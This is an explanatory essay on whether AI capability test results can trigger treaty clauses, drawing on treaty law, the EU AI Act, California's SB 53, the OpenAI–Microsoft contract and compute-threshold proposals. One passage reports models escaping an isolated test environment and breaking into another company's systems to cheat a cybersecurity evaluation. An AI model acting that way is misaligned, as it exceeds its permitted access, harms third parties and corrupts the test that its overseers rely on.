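# AI capability evaluations as legal triggers in treaties

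## What would it mean for an AI test result to trigger a treaty clause?

AI capability evaluations test what an AI model can do. Some measure abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice build a weapon. A treaty on advanced AI could include a trigger clause, which attaches a defined legal consequence to a defined finding. If a model scored above an agreed level, for example, the states in the treaty might have to hold a meeting or halt the training of larger models, or they might gain the right to stop complying with the treaty. Whether a test score can serve as a trigger depends partly on the testing and partly on treaty law.

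### Treaty obligations and how they change

Article 2 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever the states call it. A state must keep its treaty promises to the other parties until the treaty lawfully ends or changes, a principle lawyers call *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). Under Article 42, a state can end, leave or suspend a treaty only under the treaty's own provisions or on one of the grounds in the Convention. A worrying test result is not, by itself, one of those grounds.

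A government that comes to regret the treaty's terms can ask for a review, the mildest option, in which the parties meet and reconsider. A review does not itself change the terms. That requires an amendment, which needs agreement. In a treaty with many parties, the default rule in Article 40 is that an amended text does not bind a party that declines to join it. Suspension keeps the treaty in existence but pauses its obligations for one party or for all of them. Withdrawal takes a party out, which ends the treaty if it is between two states.

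Under Article 44, a state's right to suspend or withdraw from a treaty applies to the whole treaty unless the text provides otherwise or the parties agree otherwise. So a state that suspends a treaty because of an alarming test result also suspends its inspections, incident reports and other provisions, just when both sides need them most.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno argues that the test should measure how much closer the model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, compared with the tools the actor already has, and not just whether the model has an impressive skill.

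One of his examples is a trial in which 153 people did laboratory work to test whether AI models from mid-2025 helped with a multistage task. The researchers found no significant effect. In another study he cites, non-experts with a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Both findings can be right. But a treaty clause that applied when AI "helps novices produce a virus" would probably have been triggered by the second study and not the first, and the states would then have argued about whether they had meant writing protocols or doing the laboratory work.

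*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed treaties, lists several things evaluators test for besides biology, including cyberattack, deception, persuasion, weapons acquisition and a model's ability to spread copies of itself. It also quotes a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that evaluations cannot yet serve as certificates of safety. A score above a trigger clause's threshold may therefore be clear evidence of a dangerous capability, but a score below it is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

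### The parts of a trigger clause

In a hypothetical treaty, states A and B agree to limit frontier training, meaning the training of the most capable models. Under one clause, a review opens within 30 days if a model achieves a success rate of 50% or more on an agreed suite of 100 cyberattack tasks. If the review fails, either party may suspend the treaty. A trigger clause has to settle six things, and this one leaves out much of what is needed.

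| Part | What it settles | The A–B clause |
|---|---|---|
| Thing measured | Which ability matters, and in whose models | Cyberattack; silent on whose models |
| Test procedure | Who runs the test, with what tools, time and effort | An agreed suite of 100 tasks; silent on the rest |
| Threshold | The level at which the consequence follows | A success rate of 50% or more |
| Determination body | Who has authority to declare the threshold crossed | Silent |
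| Consequence | What the parties must or may then do | A review, then a right to suspend |
| Time limit | When each step starts and ends | The review opens within 30 days; no end date |

Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, words in a treaty carry their ordinary meaning unless the parties intended a special one, and "success" in a test procedure has no ordinary meaning precise enough to settle a score. It doesn't settle whether a model succeeds if it solves a task once in ten attempts, or if it cheats. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where, according to CSIS, they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Under the A–B clause, a score obtained this way would be worthless as a measurement, but the break-in would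 also be very strong evidence of cyberattack ability. Unless the drafters had addressed such a case, each party could choose the interpretation that suited it.

The treaty also lacks a body to determine whether the condition has been met. Suppose A's engineers report that a model solved 52 tasks, and B's engineers run the same suite and get 41. How much of that gap could be chance is a statistical question, but nobody in the treaty has authority to choose between the numbers. A self-judging clause, which lets each party decide for itself whether the condition is met, would resolve the dispute in A's favour, giving B reason to fear such a clause.

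The clause requires the parties to meet within 30 days but contains no rule for deciding when the talks have failed. If B likes the existing terms, it can keep attending meetings cordially for a year, and A will have trouble showing that its right to suspend has arisen.

The A–B clause combines two kinds of trigger. The first step is a review trigger, which requires the parties to meet and reconsider the terms. The right to suspend is an escape trigger, which frees a party from its obligations through suspension or withdrawal. A and B could instead have written a tightening trigger, so that a score of 50% obliged both to pause training. That would be no harder legally, because they would have consented to the stricter rule in advance, so it could take effect without an amendment.

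The same score can therefore tighten a treaty's limits or release the parties from them, and the harm from a mistaken score depends on which trigger it sets off. A false alarm under a review trigger wastes some weeks of diplomats' time, while under a tightening trigger it idles data centres, and under an escape trigger it can end the treaty. It would make sense to require stronger evidence for more serious consequences, but the A–B clause uses one number for all of them. Its escape step also creates an awkward incentive. "Either party" includes the party whose own laboratory built the model, so A could gain a way out of the limits by building the kind of model they were meant to delay.

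States can also schedule reviews in advance instead of tying them to a trigger. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil under which the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to revisit the treaty's threshold, which is an amount of computing power. With a fixed date, the parties have no test result to dispute, but the review may come eleven months after a new model appears.

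### A treaty with no trigger

In a version of the treaty without this clause, A and B have agreed to limits on training but not to any terms for reviews, suspension or withdrawal. A new model then turns out to be far better at cyberattacks than anyone had planned for, and A wants to be free of the treaty.

If B agrees, the parties can end the treaty by consent at any time under Article 54. If B refuses, A has few legal grounds for ending it. Article 56 allows withdrawal from a treaty without an exit clause only where the parties intended to permit it or where the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then A must give twelve months' notice. Article 60 requires a material breach, and B has complied with the treaty. Article 61 requires the permanent disappearance or destruction of something indispensable to performance, and A can still limit its training. That leaves Article 62, fundamental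 change of circumstances, the modern form of the old doctrine of *rebus sic stantibus* ("things standing thus").

The wording of Article 62 is negative: a state may not invoke a change of circumstances unless it meets the conditions. Kulaga (2019), in *A Renaissance of the Doctrine of Rebus Sic Stantibus?*, counts five of them:

- the change must affect circumstances that existed when the parties concluded the treaty;
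- it must be fundamental;
- the parties must not have foreseen it;
- those circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent;
- the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed.

A state cannot use the article against a treaty that establishes a boundary, or if its own breach caused the change. If the plea succeeds, the state may terminate the treaty, withdraw from it or suspend it.

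The leading case is the *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), decided by the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build and run two systems of locks on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros, as a single joint project for electricity, navigation and flood protection. In May 1989, after intense criticism of the project at home, Hungary suspended its work at Nagymaros until experts had finished further studies, and that October it abandoned the site. Czechoslovakia had nearly finished its own part, and in November 1991 it started building a substitute, "Variant C", on its own territory. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that it would terminate the treaty six days later. That October Czechoslovakia dammed the river and diverted between 80 and 90 per cent of its water, returning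 it to the main bed further downstream.

The 1977 treaty had no termination clause, so the International Court of Justice held that Hungary could rely only on the limited grounds in the Vienna Convention. The Court applied these as customary law because both states had ratified the Convention too late for it to govern the treaty directly. Hungary argued necessity, impossibility, fundamental change of circumstances, material breach by Czechoslovakia, and new norms of environmental law. The Court rejected all five arguments and found, by eleven votes to four, that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty.

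Hungary argued that circumstances had changed, citing the political upheaval since 1977, the project's shrinking profitability, and advances in environmental knowledge and law. The International Court of Justice accepted that politics had been relevant to the bargain, but found that the political conditions of 1977 were not an essential basis for a treaty about energy, floods and shipping. It said the project might well have looked less profitable in 1992, but not by enough to transform what each side had to do. Nor did the judges consider the new developments in environmental knowledge "completely unforeseen". They added that three articles of the treaty, on water quality, nature and fishing interests, were "designed to accommodate change", so the parties could take new knowledge into account without ending the treaty.

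The Court described those three articles as general, so they required little until the parties negotiated specific duties. In the negotiations, Hungary insisted that construction stop before any environmental investigation, arguing that further building would prejudice the outcome. Czechoslovakia was willing to study the matter but would not stop building. A and B would have the same dispute in the first week of their review, over whether training may continue while they talk.

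A weak review clause in an AI treaty could be worse than none for a state that may later want to leave. The clause gives the state no exit, and it makes the plea under Article 62 harder to win because it is evidence that the parties expected change and had provided for it.

### Could a foreseen but untimed jump qualify?

States that negotiate limits on AI will do so because they expect models to improve. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article on how such agreements might work, treats it as likely that progress at the current pace will produce increasingly capable systems unless something interrupts it. Nobody can say when those systems will arrive. Suppose the best model solves 10 of the 100 tasks when A and B sign, and both governments expect the number to rise slowly, but two years later a single release solves 80. Can A say that it did not foresee this?

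*Termination of Maritime Boundaries Due to a Fundamental Change of Circumstances* (Árnadóttir, 2016) offers the best support for A, because it reads the condition as subjective. Article 62 refers to changes "not foreseen by the parties" rather than "unforeseeable" changes, so foresight seems to defeat the plea only if the parties were actually aware that the change would occur. It is unclear how accurate that awareness must be. A would argue that it foresaw gradual progress but not a leap, or that it knew a leap might come but not that one would.

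Other authorities count against A. Gerald Fitzmaurice, who prepared an early draft of the rule, thought that the plea should fail if reasonable foresight could have anticipated the change, or if the treaty anticipated it, even by implication. The phrase "completely unforeseen" in the Danube judgment suggests that partial foresight is enough to defeat a claim, and A had more than that. A similar dispute arose in 2019, when the UK's Attorney General suggested that Britain might use the doctrine to leave the Northern Ireland "backstop" in its withdrawal agreement with the European Union. Kulaga reports that critics objected that a state cannot call a change unforeseen when people had it in mind from the time the treaty was concluded. A probably loses this point, though a court could treat a change as unforeseen if it involved a new kind of ability that no expert had thought possible, rather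 than an expected ability that arrived early.

A has a stronger case that the changed circumstances were an essential basis of consent. According to Árnadóttir, A need only show that different circumstances would have produced a substantively different treaty, not that there would have been no treaty. Preambles are good evidence of what mattered to the parties, so A and B could have recorded in theirs that the limits rested on the assumption that no model could carry out serious cyberattacks alone. But the more plainly they state the assumption, the harder it is for A to argue that they never considered that it might fail. B must also have shared the assumption. In 1925 a German court refused to release Bremen from part of a treaty with Prussia because the circumstances that had changed were essential only to Bremen.

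The condition that obligations must change radically may be an even bigger obstacle than foresight. A promised to keep its training below a limit, and after the jump it must still do the same thing. Keeping the promise may now be more dangerous, or may require A to give up more of an advantage, but Hungary's similar argument about profitability failed. Árnadóttir notes that Iceland lost on this ground when it tried to escape an agreement with Britain about fishing limits. In that dispute, the International Court of Justice also rejected Iceland's appeal to changed legal opinion, noting that Iceland had already received benefits under the agreement. If B had spent two years holding back its own laboratories, it could likewise argue that A had already benefited.

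A might still be able to rely on the change even if the model came from one of its own companies. Pakistan once proposed to bar any state that had "substantially contributed" to the change from relying on it. The International Law Commission's *Law of Treaties*, a 1966 record of the drafting, shows the rapporteur putting that idea to his colleagues. The final text bars a state only where the change results from its own breach, so research within the treaty's limits would not prevent A from relying on the change.

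Together, these conditions make A's plea unlikely to succeed in court. Kulaga quotes a description of the doctrine as "a car that has never left the garage". The doctrine has had some use in bargaining. Árnadóttir recounts that Russia invoked it in 1870 to escape the neutralisation of the Black Sea, and a conference in London soon released Russia from the obligation. A powerful A might get a renegotiation in the same way, but this would depend on A's strength and very little on what the test had found.

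If B objected, even a good plea would normally take about fifteen months to reach formal conciliation. Under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention, A must notify B of its claim with reasons and then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If B objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement, and Article 66 allows conciliation only after twelve months without one. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in May 2026, according to CSIS, that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. At one doubling every five months, those tasks would be eight times as long by the time conciliation could begin.

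## Where do findings about AI capability already have legal or contractual effect?

Some lawmakers and companies have already made the choices that A and B left out of their treaty. The European Union and California impose legal duties on developers of highly capable models. OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract in which a declaration about capability would have changed their rights, and several AI companies have set their own capability thresholds. Most of these arrangements depend on a regulator or court that A and B don't have.

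### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on any company that provides a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model enters this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", as evaluated with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). A model also qualifies if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a score that qualified in 2024 may be ordinary by 2026. This keeps the category small, but nobody can specify the qualifying score in advance.

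In practice, the Act relies mostly on a much simpler measure, the amount of computation used in training. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that such a threshold is attractive because regulators can measure and verify training computation, and developers can estimate it before they start training. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will pass it, so the duty can arise before there is a finished model to test.

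Under Article 55, the provider must then evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave. It must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Here the amount of computing power triggers the duty to test, whereas in the A–B clause a test result triggers the legal duty.

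When a provider notifies the Commission, it can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception. Suppose a company spends 3 × 10^25 operations on a model but uses outdated methods, and the model falls far behind the leaders. The company can submit the poor scores, but it must persuade the Commission, and if it fails, the model stays in the category. The company can then go to the EU courts, but a challenge does not normally suspend the decision, so the duties normally continue during the dispute. Hungary and Czechoslovakia never agreed on that point, and A and B would need to settle it before signing.

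The Commission can designate highly capable models that fall below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. Article 90 lets the panel send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The panel must set out its facts and reasons, but only the Commission can classify the model. It does so using seven criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, the quality of its training data, its benchmark results and its number of users. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and only with new reasons.

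A treaty could also separate the experts who raise an alarm from the authority that rules on it. But the Commission has legal power over the companies whose models it classifies, and no institution has such power over A and B unless they create one.

The Commission can also amend the 10^25 figure, or supplement the benchmarks, as algorithms and hardware improve. In late October 2026, *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) still gave 10^25 as the figure in force. No public test appears to have shown how much evidence the rebuttal and alert procedures require.

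Findings about capability may come to matter more as the EU's compute threshold becomes outdated. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25. Developers can also produce strong models well below the threshold, for example through distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs. As the presumption catches more weak models and misses more strong ones, companies will have more reason to rebut it and the Commission will have more reason to designate models individually, and both would have to argue about what the models can do.

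### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, also starts from computing power, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest rules apply only to developers with revenue of $500 million or more. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

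The company chooses which abilities to measure, how to test them and what result is too dangerous, then decides whether its own model has reached that point. The state's role is to enforce the company's framework, and the Attorney General can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the company breaks it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to write lasting rules. Companies design the precautions because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies check their claims.

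In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and announced that it had reached the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards against it deceiving or working against its operators, which the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber ability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods. It believed that this model lacked the second ability, and it called the framework's wording ambiguous.

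The two sides agreed about the model's cyber ability, since OpenAI itself had declared the threshold crossed, but they disagreed about what had to happen next. Only the Attorney General can bring a case under SB 53, so the Midas Project could publish its reading of the framework but couldn't sue to enforce it. A company can also rewrite wording it finds inconvenient in its own framework, provided that it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A treaty threshold would be harder to change, because A could not rewrite it without B's agreement.

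California has also passed a law, SB 813, that gives outside findings a more modest role. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a developer may volunteer for an audit by an organisation with state credentials. If someone later sues the developer over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. A treaty could use the same formula, so that a determination body would treat a test result as evidence but not as conclusive.

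Moses points out that none of these laws sets a standard that a frontier model must meet before release. California published recommendations on 18 November 2026 that would change this. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

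Legislators introduced two bills along these lines on 7 December. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that endorses both, summarises AB 1 as a tougher version of SB 53, with real enforcement, evaluators embedded in the companies and a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. SB 27 is much more aggressive. It would limit the share of computing power that developers can spend on AI research, and it could lead to limits on how fast, or even how far, capabilities may advance, which the government would adjust over time. If it passes in that form, California would have something close to a tightening trigger, with a threshold the state controls.

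### OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology. The licence covered only technology that came before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board had the authority to decide when the company had built AGI.

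This was an escape trigger combined with a self-judging clause. A declaration by OpenAI's own board would have freed the company from sharing its most valuable technology. The definition offered Microsoft little protection because it named no test. The two companies could have disagreed about which work is economically valuable, and whether "most" of it means most jobs, tasks or wages.

In December 2024 the technology news outlet *The Information* reported that the companies had also agreed to define AGI financially, as the point when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Profit is easier to audit than intelligence, but it's a strange measure of capability, because a price war could keep a highly capable model below the threshold for years. If the condition was that the systems *could* generate that profit, the parties would have been arguing over a forecast.

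In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement, under which an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Less also depended on the declaration, because Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, and OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue until verification. The announcement did not name the panel's members or explain what standard of proof they would use, so much of the old argument could have become one about which experts to choose.

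The companies amended the contract again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030, subject to a cap, whatever progress its technology makes, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032. A declaration of AGI no longer changes either. The panel never had a declaration to verify, so the change doesn't show that experts couldn't have decided the question. Although the companies were also renegotiating other terms, including OpenAI's freedom to sell through other cloud providers, they could have kept a capability finding in the contract and chose fixed dates instead.

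States could also substitute a fixed date in a treaty, but they would lose more by doing so. Microsoft and OpenAI were dividing money, and a fixed date works reasonably well for that. A and B want their limits to change when the danger does, which may not happen on the date they choose.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Many of the thresholds in company frameworks come from if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, describes their general form. If a model has capability X, the company must have protections Y in place, and it will delay releasing or developing the model if they are not ready. The primer's main example of X, which it calls the "tripwire capability", is the ability to advise a malicious user well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon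 of mass destruction. A company with such a model could release it only in a form that reliably prevented determined users from getting this advice. It would also have to store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

No one can test directly whether a model has reached this tripwire, because volunteers would have to build and release the weapon. Testers use easier substitutes, such as laboratory work with a harmless organism or questions about biology. A model that does badly on the questions is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but a high score doesn't show that it is one. The Carnegie Endowment primer therefore proposes applying the protections once the tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

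A company can choose to adopt a buffer and bear the burden itself. A treaty would have to include the buffer in the threshold from the start, because otherwise B could fairly object to pausing its training over a model that both sides agreed was not yet dangerous.

The early frameworks differed in how firmly they tied a capability finding to a specific response. OpenAI's 2024 version allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below after safeguards, so development had to stop if a model still scored "critical". Google DeepMind's framework listed capability levels and possible protections, but let the company decide case by case which protections to apply at each level.

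Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was among the stricter company policies. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing training or deployment if it could not put the required protections in place. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that as a general commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also relies more on regular risk reports and a published safety roadmap, whose goals are not binding.

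Anthropic's explanation was partly that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to less careful rivals, and that governments had been slower to act than it had hoped when it wrote the first version. It also doubted that any single company could meet the security requirements it had sketched for the most capable models. Finally, models had become too good at the quick tests for Anthropic to rule out dangerous capabilities, but the results were not strong enough to show that the capabilities were present. Newer models were available before longer studies could finish.

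The point about competition is an argument for a treaty, since a pause that binds every developer doesn't penalise careful developers. A treaty would have the same problem with the evidence.

The wording of thresholds has also caused problems. Bello recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that a new model met its threshold for chemical and biological weapons "under a very literal reading", but said the model did not reach the level of risk the company had meant to capture. By Bello's account, Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May. Anthropic may well have been right about the risk, but in a treaty, B would have insisted on the literal reading, and the Vienna Convention's ordinary-meaning rule would have given B a good case.

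### Has anyone made a capability evaluation fit into law?

Critics of if-then commitments say that researchers spent years on evaluations and company policies without working out how a test result could trigger a rule that a government enforces. In their view, the only thresholds with a serious chance of becoming law were those based on computing power.

American lawmaking strongly supports this criticism. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined the models of concern by their capabilities, such as substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make biological weapons. But its reporting duties were to apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences, until the Department of Commerce wrote a more detailed definition. The US government revoked the order in 2025.

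California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, followed the same pattern. The version that the state Senate passed covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, plus any model trained with enough computation that a developer could reasonably expect it to match the benchmark performance of a 10^26-operation model from 2024. The second test was meant to keep the law current as training became more efficient. After critics complained that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed this second test and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. Even the deleted test relied on expected performance, so the law could have covered a model without anyone measuring what it could do.

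Anthropic has years of experience with capability thresholds, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes using compute and finances to decide whom the law should cover. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Capability becomes important only at a later stage, when the government could block the deployment of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm. This division seems sensible because compute and finances are easy to check, while blocking a deployment is a severe step that calls for a judgment about danger based on all the evidence.

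SB 53 and the EU's code of practice already contain much of what critics say is missing. The code, which sets out how providers can comply with the AI Act, asks companies for risk tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities". In California, a company that crosses one of its own thresholds now has a legal duty to do what its framework requires, and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about such a duty. Legislators could also build on the practice established by voluntary frameworks, in which companies test for dangerous capabilities and match their precautions to the results.

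That reply answers the claim that capability evaluations have no legal effect, but it is less help to A and B. In California and under the European code, companies choose their own thresholds. If a treaty worked that way, each party's limits would depend on thresholds chosen by the other's laboratories. The European Commission's power to designate a model based on the evidence is closest to what A and B need, but it has barely been tested in public.

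### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the most prominent American AI agreement of 2026, contains no capability threshold. President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary two-page document on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; an internal team should check that the controls work; an outside auditor or evaluator should assess them; and an independent board committee should oversee the arrangement.

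So the companies promise to measure capability, but no result obliges them to do anything beyond fixing the problems they identify. The name doesn't set a threshold either. Many researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses humans in all areas, but an executive order issued the same day defined "Super Intelligence" as everything the term "artificial intelligence" already covered. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations.

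The federal government does have thresholds in a separate voluntary framework, which leading AI companies agreed to in August 2026 and which lets officials review frontier models. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the administration does not plan to publish the framework, including its thresholds and the details of which models it covers. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a coalition of advocacy groups, asks the President to release it and argues that the government should develop it in the open. Officials may have good security reasons for keeping some tests confidential, and a treaty might need confidential tests too. But the parties to a treaty would at least have to show each other the thresholds, because one party can't dispute a finding that another's model is still below a threshold it doesn't know.

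## What have proposals for AI agreements used as the trigger?

Most proposals for an AI treaty would use training compute as the trigger, much as the EU's presumption does. A smaller group would use capability tests, and since November 2026 OpenAI has promoted a measure called pretraining loss. A and B could judge each measure by whether it tracks danger, whether a rival can check it and whether a laboratory can game it. None of these measures does well on all three. Compute is the easiest to check, capability tests track danger most closely, and pretraining loss shares some strengths and weaknesses with both.

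### Training compute

An inspector can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by how fast they work and how long the training lasts. A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second, for example, would reach 10^24 operations in about 12 days. The inspector has to know what the chips were doing, but doesn't have to test the model.

Scholefield and colleagues use compute as the trigger for audits in their own proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Above an agreed amount of compute, a developer would have to accept audits of its models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the process and could pause development if it judged, based on the audits, that the risks were unacceptable.

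The proposals start with compute mostly for practical reasons. Chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so governments can find them, count them and deny them to others. More capable models also tend to use more compute, though this is only an observed pattern. Scholefield and colleagues treat a compute threshold as an "initial filter" that picks out models that may be dangerous, leaving auditors the harder question of whether they are.

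The proposals in their review set widely different thresholds. Miotti and Wasil suggest 10^21 operations, while the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10^25, ten thousand times higher. Some proposals add a higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models. Since these authors all want to prevent roughly the same disasters, the spread suggests that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model requires.

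*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the number of operations in a training run as its trigger. The institute wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. Under the draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Scher and colleagues chose low numbers because they think that setting the limit too high would do enormous harm. The ban would cover any new model on the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24.

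The draft relies on compute because the United States and China don't trust each other, and each would want to check the other's compliance independently. Coalition governments would locate existing chips using supply-chain records, power consumption, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and would track new chips from production. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips to check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

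If each H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 would pass the 10^22 threshold in about a week but take two years to reach 10^24. A cheat could therefore avoid the approval process fairly easily with one small cluster, but would need many more chips to break the main prohibition soon enough to be useful. This is a fairly strong reason to think a rival could check compliance with that prohibition.

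Compute is weaker as a measure of danger, because a fixed limit allows more capable models every year as algorithms and data improve. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit some research into AI algorithms and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. A ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on compute, because inspectors can count chips but a better training method may be known only to a few researchers.

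The coalition could also change the thresholds after the agreement took effect, using capability tests as evidence. If a model trained with 10^23 operations could do what had once taken 10^25, the coalition would have a good reason to lower its limits. But the test result would impose no new duty until the coalition changed the threshold, which protects the parties from a mistaken score but causes delay. The draft would put an Executive Council in charge of the agreement, with the United States and China as its initial members, and either country could presumably block a change. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation by Heim and Koessler, two researchers on compute policy, to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months, which would be very fast for international diplomacy.

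A developer can also get around a compute limit by shifting work to a stage the limit doesn't count. Researchers disagree about whether a threshold should cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, or also later training and the compute a model uses to answer. A and B would have to settle this in the treaty, because if they counted only pretraining, A could stay under the limit and make its model much stronger afterwards.

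### Capability tests

The most detailed plan for making a dangerous-capability evaluation start a pause is for companies, not states. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model "fails", meaning that it shows such a capability, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer also pauses work on similar models and publishes no related research.
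3. The other developers learn of the result and pause their own similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume only when they have met certain safety thresholds.

Under this scheme, one company's test result makes its competitors pause too, which removes much of the disadvantage of reporting it. Some disadvantage remains, because the leading company loses more from a pause than one that was already behind.

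Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pause triggered by a failed test. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree among themselves to pause. They could all hire the same auditor, whose contract would let it notify all of them when any model failed. Or the law could require both the tests and the pause. The shared auditor would probably suit A and B best, because otherwise B would have to stop its laboratories whenever A's engineers reported a failure. But the auditor would need access to the best models of both rival powers.

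The scheme does not specify the threshold, which Alaga and Schuett call one of its most important and most difficult parts. They want it to be very high because a pause is so intrusive, but not so high that it misses a dangerous model, and they leave open how to strike that balance. They cite a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Leaving "sufficiently" undefined makes that statement much easier to agree with.

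They also leave open what makes another model "similar", though they mention architecture, size, training data and compute as possible criteria. Suppose A's model fails a cyberattack test and B has a model half the size, trained on different data. A will suspect that the two models are similar, but B will deny it.

A capability test tracks danger better than compute does, because it measures what the model can do. But while one country could count another's data centres from outside, it can't repeat the other's capability tests that way, and a laboratory can avoid a bad result by not testing. Alaga and Schuett expect some developers to skip tests, since testing takes time and companies want to release models quickly. They suggest whistleblower programmes and outside investigators with the right to read documents and interview staff.

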